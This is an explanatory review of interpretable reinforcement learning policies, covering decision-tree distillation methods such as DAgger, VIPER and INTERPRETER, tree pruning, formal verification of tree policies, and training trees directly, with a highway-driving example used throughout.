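# Interpretable agent policies: decision trees, causal models and compositional language, and their use in designing agents with people

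## What a policy is, and what it means to understand one

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In most of the field's well-known results in board games, video games and robotics, the policy is a neural network. A person can run such a policy and watch what happens, but cannot read it. Researchers have therefore also represented policies as decision trees, since at least the 1990s, and later as programs and natural-language plans. Some researchers keep the network and explain its actions with a causal model, which describes how variables affect one another.

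### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, each a list of feature values, $s = \{f_1, \dots, f_n\}$. $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

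At each step the agent observes the state, acts, collects a reward and arrives in a new state. A deterministic policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$, with one action for every state; a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with discounting: three rewards of 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ give $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. Because chance enters into it, the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

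$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. A designer can compare $Q$ across the actions in a given state to see how much the choice matters there.

The definition doesn't specify the form of $\pi$, which can be a table, a network, a tree or a program. Two policies of quite different form can choose the same action in every state, so if one is easier to understand than the other, their behaviour can't be the reason.

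### A highway car in three tests

Take an invented example, a car on a highway. Its state has three features: the gap ahead in metres, its own speed in metres per second, and whether the left lane is free. It has three actions: keep going, brake, move left. The reward is positive for each second near a target speed and heavily negative for a collision. A decision tree policy for this car might look like this:

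```
Is the gap ahead under 40 m?
├─ no  → keep going
└─ yes → Is the left lane free?
         ├─ yes → move left
         └─ no  → Is own speed above 20 m/s?
                  ├─ yes → brake
                  └─ no  → keep going
```

Suppose the gap is 25 m, the speed is 28 m/s, and another car occupies the left lane. The gap is under 40 m, so the second test applies. The left lane is not free, so the third test applies. The speed is above 20 m/s, so the car brakes. The reader can also see that the car would have moved left if the left lane had been free.

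### Why visible weights are not enough

A small neural network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs could do the same job. It has 4,611 adjustable numbers, which anyone can print. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. A person could confirm by hand, with 4,480 multiplications, that this network also brakes in the state above.

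At the end, that person would still not have a reason for the action. A weight in the second layer multiplies the output of a unit that mixes gap, speed and lane. In every state where that unit outputs zero, the weight has no effect. So no single weight has a meaning that holds from one state to the next. Topin and colleagues describe the difficulty similarly, as thousands to millions of parameters interacting in complex and non-linear ways.

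A policy made of numbers can still be understandable. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a policy for MountainCar, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The policy consists of three weighted sums of position and velocity, one per action, and the car takes the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5 and velocity 0, the sums are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car takes the third action, pushing right. A little algebra shows that at that position the car pushes left if its velocity is below about −0.009, and right at nearly every higher velocity. Nobody can work out such a rule from 4,611 numbers that switch in and out of use.

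### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that produces the output. The highway tree easily meets this standard. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity spans only a few orders of magnitude.

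A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree test such as "gap under 40 m" meets this standard. But Lipton warns against taking the parts at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age or immunodeficiency. Similarly, the effect of a test in a tree depends on the tests before it. "Speed above 20 m/s" leads to braking only when two earlier tests have established that the gap is short and the left lane is blocked.

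Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but deep learning offers no comparable guarantee. A policy can lack algorithmic transparency and still be transparent in one of the other two senses. For example, researchers can fit a tree to a network's actions, a procedure known as distillation, and the tree may be perfectly simulatable even though the training behind it is opaque.

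Lipton was writing about supervised learning, where a model predicts labels, and he explicitly set reinforcement learning aside, but others have applied his terms to it. Topin and colleagues credit decision trees with all three properties, though a tree must be small to be simulatable and have interpretable inputs to be decomposable. Under algorithmic transparency they include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a policy behaves in a specified way. This stretches the term, since verification examines the finished tree and Lipton meant the way a model learns. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that the definitions yield much insight about a reinforcement learning system as a whole. They prefer to apply them separately to the inputs, to the models of the environment and the reward, and to the decision rule.

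Policies are further complicated because each action changes the next state, whereas a classifier only makes a prediction. Someone who understands the highway tree knows what the car does at a gap of 25 m, but where the car will be ten seconds later also depends on the transition function, which the tree does not contain. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, distinguishes between explaining the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, and a single action in a single state.

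Following one of a tree's decisions is different from understanding the whole policy. Lipton noticed that a tree can grow very large while the path from root to leaf stays short, and he suggested two kinds of simulatability accordingly. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, any one decision takes only ten tests, but reading the whole tree means reading 1,023. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, set a limit of 1,024 leaves when they copied networks into trees, and their trees for MountainCar, a problem with two features and three actions, had as many as 340. They conclude that a policy has to be compact as well as explicit. Kohler and colleagues rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, then measure the time a computer takes to produce one action and the size of the policy in bytes. They use these as stand-ins for the human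 effort of following one decision and of reading the whole policy. Which kind of understanding matters depends on the reader. An accident investigator may need to follow only one decision, while a designer who wants to rule out a behaviour needs to understand the whole tree.

### Reading the policy or explaining it afterwards

The alternative to a readable policy is to keep the network as the policy and explain it after training, which is called post hoc explanation. Glanois and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a passive quality of the model itself and "explainability" for an operation that someone performs on it from outside, though they note that much of the literature uses the words interchangeably.

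If the highway tree drives the car, its tests are the reason the car brakes, so the tree cannot be a false account of why it brakes. If a network drives and somebody offers the same tree as an explanation, the network may act differently from the tree in some states, and the reader cannot tell which ones by looking at the tree. Researchers call the degree of match between the two fidelity. Saulières classes trees that imitate a network as "surrogate models", a label that fits less well once the tree drives the car itself.

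In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton describes a reinforcement learning system in which Krening and colleagues used one model to choose actions and trained another to explain the strategy in words, matching explanations from human players. Such explanations can sound plausible and still misdescribe the agent's decisions. Lipton does see an advantage in post hoc explanations, because the opaque model keeps all of its predictive performance. He also notes that people may well explain their own decisions this way.

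### Readable inputs

All of this assumes the features mean something to the reader. A tree over raw camera images might begin with "is pixel 14,203 brighter than 90?", which is as explicit as a test on the gap but means nothing to a person. Glanois and colleagues therefore treat intelligible inputs as a first step. Designers can supply objects and the relations between them directly, or a separate system can extract them from images. Kohler and colleagues ran their Atari experiments on versions of the games that describe the objects on the screen instead of giving the pixels. Ringer and Tokic, drawing on earlier work by Freitas, grant that people could even find a larger tree with understandable attributes easier to read than a smaller one without them.

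Readable inputs have drawbacks, though. A feature like "gap ahead" has to be computed from camera or radar data, often by another neural network. If the gap is overestimated, the car brakes too late, and the error isn't visible in the tree. Feature names can also mislead. Suppose "left lane free" means only that no car is alongside at this moment. The rule "if the left lane is free, move left" sounds sensible, but a car that follows it will pull out in front of someone approaching fast from behind. Lipton describes a related tradeoff in linear models, which often need heavily hand-engineered features to perform as well as deep networks. The rule stays simple, but its inputs become hard to interpret.

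### The design loop

People chose the car's features, actions and reward before it learned anything. For reasons like this, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning always has people in the loop, even when the agent ends up acting alone. They divide the work into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and a team can return to an earlier phase. In development, specialists define the states, actions and reward. During learning, people may give feedback, advice or demonstrations. In evaluation, domain experts decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training or was given the wrong problem. Human-in-the-loop design means building an agent in rounds like these, with people inspecting, correcting or specifying its behaviour. Early design is the period before deployment when the team can still choose the features,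 the reward and a first policy. For the development phase, Retzlaff and colleagues recommend interpretable models, naming decision trees, causal models and compositional language.

With a readable policy, a designer chooses features and a reward, trains the policy, reads the result, corrects it and trains again. In the last leaf of the highway tree, for example, the car keeps going whenever the gap is under 40 m, the left lane is occupied and its speed is 20 m/s or less. That includes a gap of 5 m at 15 m/s, at which the car would hit a stationary car in front in a third of a second. A designer can find this fault by reading the tree, while simulated drives would expose it only if they happened to include dense, slow traffic. The leaf does not show the cause of the fault, however. The reward may punish slow collisions too lightly, or the training may have contained few traffic jams. A designer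 who guesses wrong may well get the same leaf after retraining.

Correcting a design early takes less work because later steps depend on the first choices. Before training, redefining "left lane free" to include cars approaching from behind takes a new line in a specification. After training, the same change alters what the policy's inputs mean, so the team has to train, read and test the policy again. After deployment, the team also has to update every car on the road. Retzlaff and colleagues make the general point that decisions in the development phase affect everything after it and are hard to change. Their example is a forestry robot whose wrongly specified reward could keep it from learning even basic navigation. The amount of work an early correction saves will vary by project.

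Retzlaff and colleagues repeat a caution from Glanois and colleagues that explanations of a network make little sense before it is fully trained, because it has no coherent behaviour yet to explain. An odd leaf in a tree copied from a half-trained network may reflect a bad reward or just too little training. Retzlaff and colleagues assign the explanations of the development phase to reinforcement learning experts, and they consider it the only phase that can do without interactive explanations. Domain experts join from the learning phase on. Having drivers or doctors help shape an agent from its first draft would therefore go further than this framework does, and it would depend on whether they can follow a policy that a specialist finds clear.

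## Copying a trained network into a decision tree

Distillation fits a decision tree to the actions of a trained network, the teacher, and the tree then replaces the network in the finished agent. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives the best-known argument for this approach. A tree can represent a very complex policy, because it can have as many branches as the task needs. Its structure is also simple enough for existing software to prove properties of it, though the right tree is hard to find.

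Their evidence came from cart-pole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for 200 steps. An earlier method that retrains a tree during reinforcement learning reached a return of only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Brown and Petrik (2018) had similar trouble in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Methods*. Their groups of trees, trained by trial and error, needed 8,000 to 10,000 practice runs to get close to the maximum, which a network began to reach after about 400.

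Bastani and colleagues drew on earlier work by Ba and Caruana, who argued that deep networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train. If so, a good tree may well exist even when trial and error fails to find it. A trained network makes that tree much easier to find, because designers can use the network to get a good action for as many states as they like. Fitting a tree to these pairs of states and actions is ordinary supervised learning, and it works with any network architecture or training algorithm.

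### Behaviour cloning and its compounding errors

The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which records the states the teacher visits and the actions it takes there, then trains a model to predict the action from the state. Brown and Petrik did this with boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On cart-pole, their ensemble lasted the full 200 steps in every episode and did better than its teacher, which they suspect had overfitted. On mountain car, it matched a teacher trained with SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They concede that both problems are very simple.

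Unlike errors in ordinary prediction, a cloned tree's errors can lead it into states that its training data don't cover. Suppose the teacher in the highway example never lets the gap fall below 30 m, so the data contain no state with a gap of 15 m. If the copied tree brakes a moment too late and the gap shrinks to 15 m, its next action depends on whichever leaf that state happens to fall into. That action may be wrong too, which would take the car even further from the states in the data.

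Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the resulting bound. Let $J$ be the total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the copy's error rate on states the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected extra loss would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. If the first mistake ruins all the remaining steps, the expected extra loss is about 5, and the upper bound is 10. In some problems, the extra loss does grow with the square of $T$.

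Ross and colleagues also showed the effect in two video games, using linear controllers as the copies. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a human steered around a track that floats in space. Training the copy on more of the human's laps didn't reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle because the teacher had never been in that position.

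Later theory is more favourable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version that maximises the probability the copy assigns to the teacher's actions, instead of counting disagreements. For a deterministic teacher, the bound on the difference between the copy's episodes and the teacher's doesn't grow with episode length, and it falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate. A bound that falls to zero can hold only if some policy in the permitted class behaves exactly as the teacher does. Often no tree small enough to read will match a network exactly, so the guarantee often won't apply here.

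### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects data in the states that the copy itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a first copy to these pairs.
3. Run the copy. In every state it reaches, record the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, and fit a new copy to the whole dataset.
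5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep the copy that does best in validation.

In the highway example, the first tree drives into the 15 m gap. Step 3 adds that state to the data with the teacher's action, "brake", so the next tree is trained on an example of braking there. After 15 rounds in Super Tux Kart, the copy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the copies learned to free themselves from obstacles.

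DAgger needs a teacher that can supply actions for states the teacher would never have entered on its own. Querying a network thousands of times is easy, whereas a human expert would tire. However, the network's actions may be poor in states far from those it was trained on, and DAgger trains the tree to copy them anyway.

DAgger's guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any policy in the permitted class achieves on the states gathered over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The factor $u$ is small when the teacher can recover in a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ when one wrong action loses all the remaining reward in the episode, and the bound then grows quadratically with $T$ again.

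### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger gives every disagreement with the teacher the same weight. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of a learner driving near the edge of a cliff, where a steering error that sends the car over counts the same as a harmless one. This is especially wasteful for a small tree, which has so few tests that using them on harmless distinctions leaves fewer for dangerous ones.

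Bastani and colleagues measured a mistake by the return it loses. If the tree takes action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$ and the teacher $\pi^*$ takes over afterwards, the loss is $V^{\pi^*}(s) - Q^{\pi^*}(s, \pi(s))$. They proved that these losses, summed over the states the tree visits, equal in expectation the entire difference in return between tree and teacher. Nobody knows which action the tree will choose before fitting it, so they weight each state by the worst case:

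$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi^*}(s, a).$$

Suppose that in one state the two available actions have values 10 and −90. The teacher takes the better action, so $V = 10$ and the weight is $10 - (-90) = 100$. In another state, the values are 10 and 9, so the weight is 1. If the dataset holds 50 states like the second for every critical state like the first, a tree that is wrong in every critical state and right in all the others still agrees with the teacher 98% of the time. After weighting, the critical states make up two-thirds of the data, so the fitting algorithm is much more likely to choose tests that classify them correctly.

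The weight is crude in that it uses only the best and worst action values. Adding a third action with value 9 to actions with values 10 and −90 leaves the weight at 100, even if the only difficulty is telling the actions with values 10 and 9 apart.

An artificial problem in the same paper shows that counting disagreements can be badly misleading. The agent moves along a line, and the teacher earns a return of $T$, say 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state on its path except one, where it misses the turn to the reward and so earns 0. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but reaches a second reward worth between 29 and 30.

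The tree-fitting algorithm that uses this weight is VIPER. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the latest tree (in the first round, the teacher) and record the teacher's action in every state reached.
2. Add these pairs to the dataset.
3. Draw a new sample from the dataset, choosing each pair with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the root down, choosing at each node the test that best separates the actions.

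After the last round, VIPER returns the best tree from any round. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 games each. When the teacher network outputs action probabilities and has no $Q$, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead, which gives more weight to states where the network assigns some action a very low probability. This weight reflects the network's confidence, which may differ from how much reward a wrong action would lose.

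Bastani and colleagues proved a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the general form of VIPER's weighted algorithm. The proof requires a learning method with guarantees that CART lacks, so the bound does not cover the tree version, which they describe as a heuristic. *MAVIPER* (2022) later extended VIPER to settings with several agents.

### Tree sizes and returns in 2018

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
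|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The node counts include leaves, so the cart-pole tree has one test and two actions. The teacher for Atari Pong played from screen images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, and its tree's return was about 4% lower than the teacher's.

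Weighting made the trees much smaller in these experiments. To reach a perfect 21 in Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes and VIPER needed 769. For a return of 20, they needed 3,459 and 127. A designer who wanted to read the VIPER tree might give up the last point to have 642 fewer nodes.

### What the proofs covered

Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are easier to verify. The simplest property they checked was robustness, which is how far every feature can change before the policy picks a different action. Each leaf of an axis-parallel tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so the robustness at a given state is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. For example, suppose the highway car has a gap of 25 m and a speed of 28 m/s, and the left lane stays blocked. The car stops braking only if the gap rises by 15 m or the speed falls by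 8 m/s, so the robustness at that state is 8.

For the Atari Pong tree, this calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, then a leading tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The network it checked was trained separately and was not the tree's teacher. In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues object that such timings compare two very different programs, which makes them weak evidence that trees are more interpretable.

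Bastani and colleagues obtained a stronger result for toy Pong, a simplified game in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth. They set out to prove that the tree never loses. They showed that it is enough for a ball starting in the upper half of the screen to return there within a fixed number of steps, because the argument then repeats. The ball's motion and the tree's actions can both be written as linear rules over regions of the state space. They then used Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose.

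Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, even though the tree had averaged a perfect 250 over 50 test games. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in that region, and Z3 confirmed in under 5 seconds that no counterexample remained. Lengthening the paddle slightly also worked. The original network did not lose from that position, but they had no way of knowing whether it lost from others.

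The cart-pole proofs were more limited. One showed that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step task, using a linear approximation of the physics. The other concerned stability, meaning that the system settles at its goal. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, so Bastani and colleagues proved stability for another tree, which they fitted to a classical controller designed with a model of the physics rather than to a neural network. Robustness can be checked from the tree alone, but proving the other properties requires a model of the environment, and a proof holds only as far as that model is accurate.

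### INTERPRETER

A computer can check a tree with 769 nodes in seconds, but few people would want to read one. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) criticized VIPER's trees as hard to read because of their size in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, INTERPRETER, produces much smaller trees and prints them as Python programs.

INTERPRETER first removes idle features, which never change during play. In Pong, for example, the paddles only move vertically, so their horizontal positions carry no information. In Seaquest, a submarine game, this step cuts the number of features from 172 to 54.

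Next, INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of remaining features as a new feature. A single test can then check whether the paddle is above the ball, which is an oblique test with weights 1 and −1. On the Atari games, trees without such tests never came close to the teacher's performance. Masking matters because it limits the number of differences, since 172 features have 14,706 pairs and 54 have 1,431. Without masking, the program ran out of memory on the games with the most features.

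INTERPRETER otherwise resembles VIPER. It fits ten trees in successive rounds, adding 10,000 steps of play each time. It uses the VIPER weight when the teacher has a $Q$-function and the actions are discrete, and plain DAgger otherwise. A limit on the number of leaves keeps each tree small. INTERPRETER then converts the best tree into if-else statements and finally merges branches that lead to the same action.

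One printed program for Pong has six if-statements and scores 15.5 out of a possible 21. Its first condition is that the paddle's vertical position minus the ball's is at most −0.59, in rescaled screen units. If the difference is −0.7 and the ball's horizontal position is 0.2, the first condition holds, but the second fails because the ball is not far enough left. The third also fails because it requires a difference of −0.81 or less, so the paddle stays where it is.

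INTERPRETER's 64-node trees matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the other two scores comparable, though elsewhere they report that no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher in Tennis. Trees with as few as 16 nodes did better than their teachers on the classic control problems and on three of the Atari games. Among the simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed on the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper, which must keep their balance. It also produced poor trees when the teacher had not finished learning. Extraction took a few minutes. The programs were short enough for people to edit by hand, and 19 machine learning practitioners rated them above three alternatives.

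Kohler and colleagues say that the difference features remain easy to understand because they represent distances. That is true when both features are positions on the same axis. But the Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's vertical one, and a program for fertilising maize subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. The maize program reproduced a human expert's rule with 100% accuracy, applying three doses at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing, but an agronomist would not recognise the condition "nitrogen minus days is below −17.5". Restricting differences to features with the same unit would rule out conditions like this, though it might reduce performance.

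### Whether the weighting helps

INTERPRETER also tested VIPER's main idea. For a given teacher and number of nodes, Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees performed about equally well, including on Atari Pong, where VIPER's weighted trees had been a tenth the size of unweighted ones. They suggest that the teacher may have lacked a well-estimated $Q$-function, that the oblique tests may have made the weighting unnecessary, or that the result may depend on how tree size was limited, since they limited the number of leaves whereas Bastani and colleagues limited depth.

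In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues compared cloning, DAgger and the weighted version by fitting about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear rules and small networks. Cloning was clearly less efficient than DAgger on the classic control problems and the simulated robots. On Atari, the weighted version did best. They used the weighting only with teachers that compute a $Q$-function, whereas the earlier Pong comparison had substituted log-probabilities. The Atari results fit the first of the three explanations, but they rest on only about 400 policies and pool trees with other kinds of model. A designer whose teacher has a trustworthy $Q$-function has good reason to try the weighting, but shouldn't count on a tenfold reduction in size.

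In that evaluation, INTERPRETER's copies almost always matched their teachers on classic control tasks, but on average they performed worse than their teachers on robot tasks and Atari games.

### Pruning the copied tree

A designer can also start with a large tree and prune it. Ringer and Tokic, in work still under revision in 2026, compared three ways of pruning their copied trees. After each cut, they merged any pair of neighbouring leaves with the same action, which does not change the policy's behaviour.

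The first method cuts off everything below a given depth and replaces it with the most common action there. The second removes the tests below a node when nearly all the training states that reach it have the same action. It measures how mixed the actions are by $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of action $k$. A node with 95% "keep going" and 5% "brake" scores 0.095, against 0.5 for an even split, so the tests below it are early candidates for removal. But the 5% may be the states in which braking prevents a crash. Pruning by purity has the same problem as counting disagreements in DAgger.

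Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, checks for this by running the policy. It counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones, and measures the return again. If the return falls too far below the previous level or below a fixed minimum, the method restores the nodes and tries removing half the batch, to find the rarely visited nodes that matter. It did better than the other two methods in most environments.

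Before pruning, most of the trees came close to their teachers, scoring 488 against 500 on CartPole and −102 against −101 on MountainCar. On LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the tree outscored its teacher by 233 to 149. On the harder robot tasks, the trees scored much lower than their teachers, with 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on Walker2d. The HalfCheetah result is surprising given INTERPRETER's success with 64 nodes. Ringer and Tokic cite INTERPRETER's method but describe fitting a standard tree to data from the teacher, without mentioning difference features or repeated rounds, which may explain the gap.

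They give detailed returns during pruning for a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, where the teacher scored 262:

| Leaves | Mean return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (unpruned) | 236.5 | 90% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

A tree with 32 leaves kept most of the return of a tree 32 times its size and did considerably better than the tree with 121 leaves. The standard deviations range from 91 to 164, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little. In most environments, pruning reduced the return slowly at first and then sharply beyond some size. It is better to test the whole series of pruned trees, since stopping at the first bad result would have missed the 32-leaf tree.

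On CartPole, the last pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without loss. Ringer and Tokic measured interpretability only by counting leaves and ran no user study. Pruning changes the policy, so any proof about the larger tree has to be repeated for the smaller one.

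## Training the decision tree itself

Copying a teacher policy into a small decision tree relies on there being a tree of that size that behaves much like the teacher. If there isn't one, the best small tree may act quite differently from the teacher, and a designer has to search for it by optimising the tree's own return.

Topin and colleagues built an artificial problem, PotholeWorld, to show the difference. An agent travels 50 units along a three-lane road and earns a reward equal to the distance covered. The reward is 10% lower in the first lane. The other two lanes contain potholes, one every 1 to 2 units, and hitting one reduces the reward by 5. The only feature is the agent's position. Each step covers at most one unit, so one of the two potholed lanes is always clear. A perfect agent therefore never needs the first lane and earns 50.

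A tree with only one leaf must take the same lane every time. Always taking the first lane earns 45, while always taking the second hits about 17 potholes and returns about −35. A tree fitted to the perfect driver's actions can't choose the first lane, because that action never appears in its data. VIPER's weighting doesn't help, since it changes how often a state appears but not the action recorded for it. When Topin and colleagues limited tree depth, VIPER's shallow trees kept imitating the teacher and earned little, while directly trained trees took the first lane instead. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) calls this the imitation gap.

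In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued more generally for training a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one. An explanation that always matched the network would make the network unnecessary, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. This objection doesn't apply to a tree that is copied from a network and then replaces it. But if the aim is a readable policy, training a network first is an unnecessary step, and PotholeWorld shows that it can lead to the wrong tree. According to Xiong and colleagues, Rudin ranked optimising sparse logical models, such as decision trees, first among the grand challenges of interpretable machine learning.

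### Why trees are hard to train

PPO, a standard algorithm for training networks, runs the policy, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and slightly adjusts every weight to make the better actions more likely. To find the direction of these adjustments, it needs the gradient, the rate at which the policy's output changes with each weight.

A tree has no useful gradient. In the highway tree, moving the first threshold from 40 m to 39 m doesn't change what the car does at a gap of 25 m. The action there changes only when the threshold passes 25 m, and then it changes all at once. An algorithm also can't shift a test from gap to speed by a small amount. Trying every tree isn't practical either. With 10 features and 10 possible thresholds for each, there are 100 possible tests per node and $10^{14}$ ways to fill the seven nodes of a depth-3 tree.

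Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because changing the tree changes the states it encounters. If training raises the first threshold from 40 m to 60 m, the car changes lanes earlier and spends less time close behind slow traffic, so experience collected with the old tree becomes a poor guide to the new one. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* that a change near the top of a tree can send many states down different paths, which makes training unstable. Copying a teacher avoids much of this trouble because the teacher can supply an action in any state the car reaches.

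### Growing the tree one split at a time

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) avoids gradients by growing the tree during trial and error. Earlier methods of this kind split a leaf if this made the estimated action values more accurate, which can add unnecessary tests. For example, braking might be a car's best action at gaps of both 10 m and 30 m, but be worth 3 at one and 8 at the other. A test that separates the two gaps makes the estimates more accurate but doesn't change what the car does.

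Conservative Q-Improvement starts with a single leaf and splits a leaf only when the policy's expected return would rise by enough. Each leaf stores a value for every action, and also keeps a list of possible splits with estimated action values for both sides. The estimated gain from a split is

$$V\left[v_L\left(\max_a Q_L(a) - Q(a_t)\right) + v_R\left(\max_a Q_R(a) - Q(a_t)\right)\right].$$

Here $V$ reflects how often the agent reaches the leaf, and $v_L$ and $v_R$ are the shares of those visits that would go left and right. $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the action values on each side, and $Q(a_t)$ is the leaf's current value for the action just taken. For example, suppose the agent reaches a leaf directly below the root 30% of the time and takes an action worth 5. If that action remains the best on the left, another action is worth 9 on the right, and visits split equally, the gain is $0.3 \times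 (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 4) = 0.6$.

The algorithm makes the best split if that split's gain exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold slightly, by 0.01% per step in the experiments. After a split, the threshold returns to its starting value, which gives the new leaves time to collect experience before the next split.

Roth and colleagues tested Conservative Q-Improvement on RobotNav, in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over ten trials, the trees averaged 20 nodes and a return of −18.6. Trees from an earlier tree-growing method averaged 194 nodes and a return of −75.7, and their return fell to −102.6 when they were limited to about 20 nodes. With settings chosen for small size, Conservative Q-Improvement produced trees of 7 nodes. Nine of those ten trials averaged a return of −18.8, and the tenth failed to learn a good policy.

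Roth and colleagues did not compare their method with distilled trees. The method also never revises a split, so a poor test at the root stays there permanently. They suggest rebalancing the tree during training as future work.

### Soft tests and the cost of hardening them

Another solution is to replace each yes-or-no test with a gradual one. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, train trees of this kind. A soft test sends a share $p$ of each state down one branch and the rest down the other, using the sigmoid function:

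$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (w \cdot s - c)}}.$$

The vector $w$ gives a weight to every feature, $c$ is the threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the share rises around the threshold. Each leaf contributes to the final action probabilities in proportion to the share that reaches it. All these numbers have gradients, so PPO can train the tree as it would a neural network.

A soft tree isn't readable, because each test mixes many features and every leaf affects every decision. Designers therefore harden it after training by keeping one feature per test, replacing the sigmoid with a threshold, and giving each leaf its most probable action.

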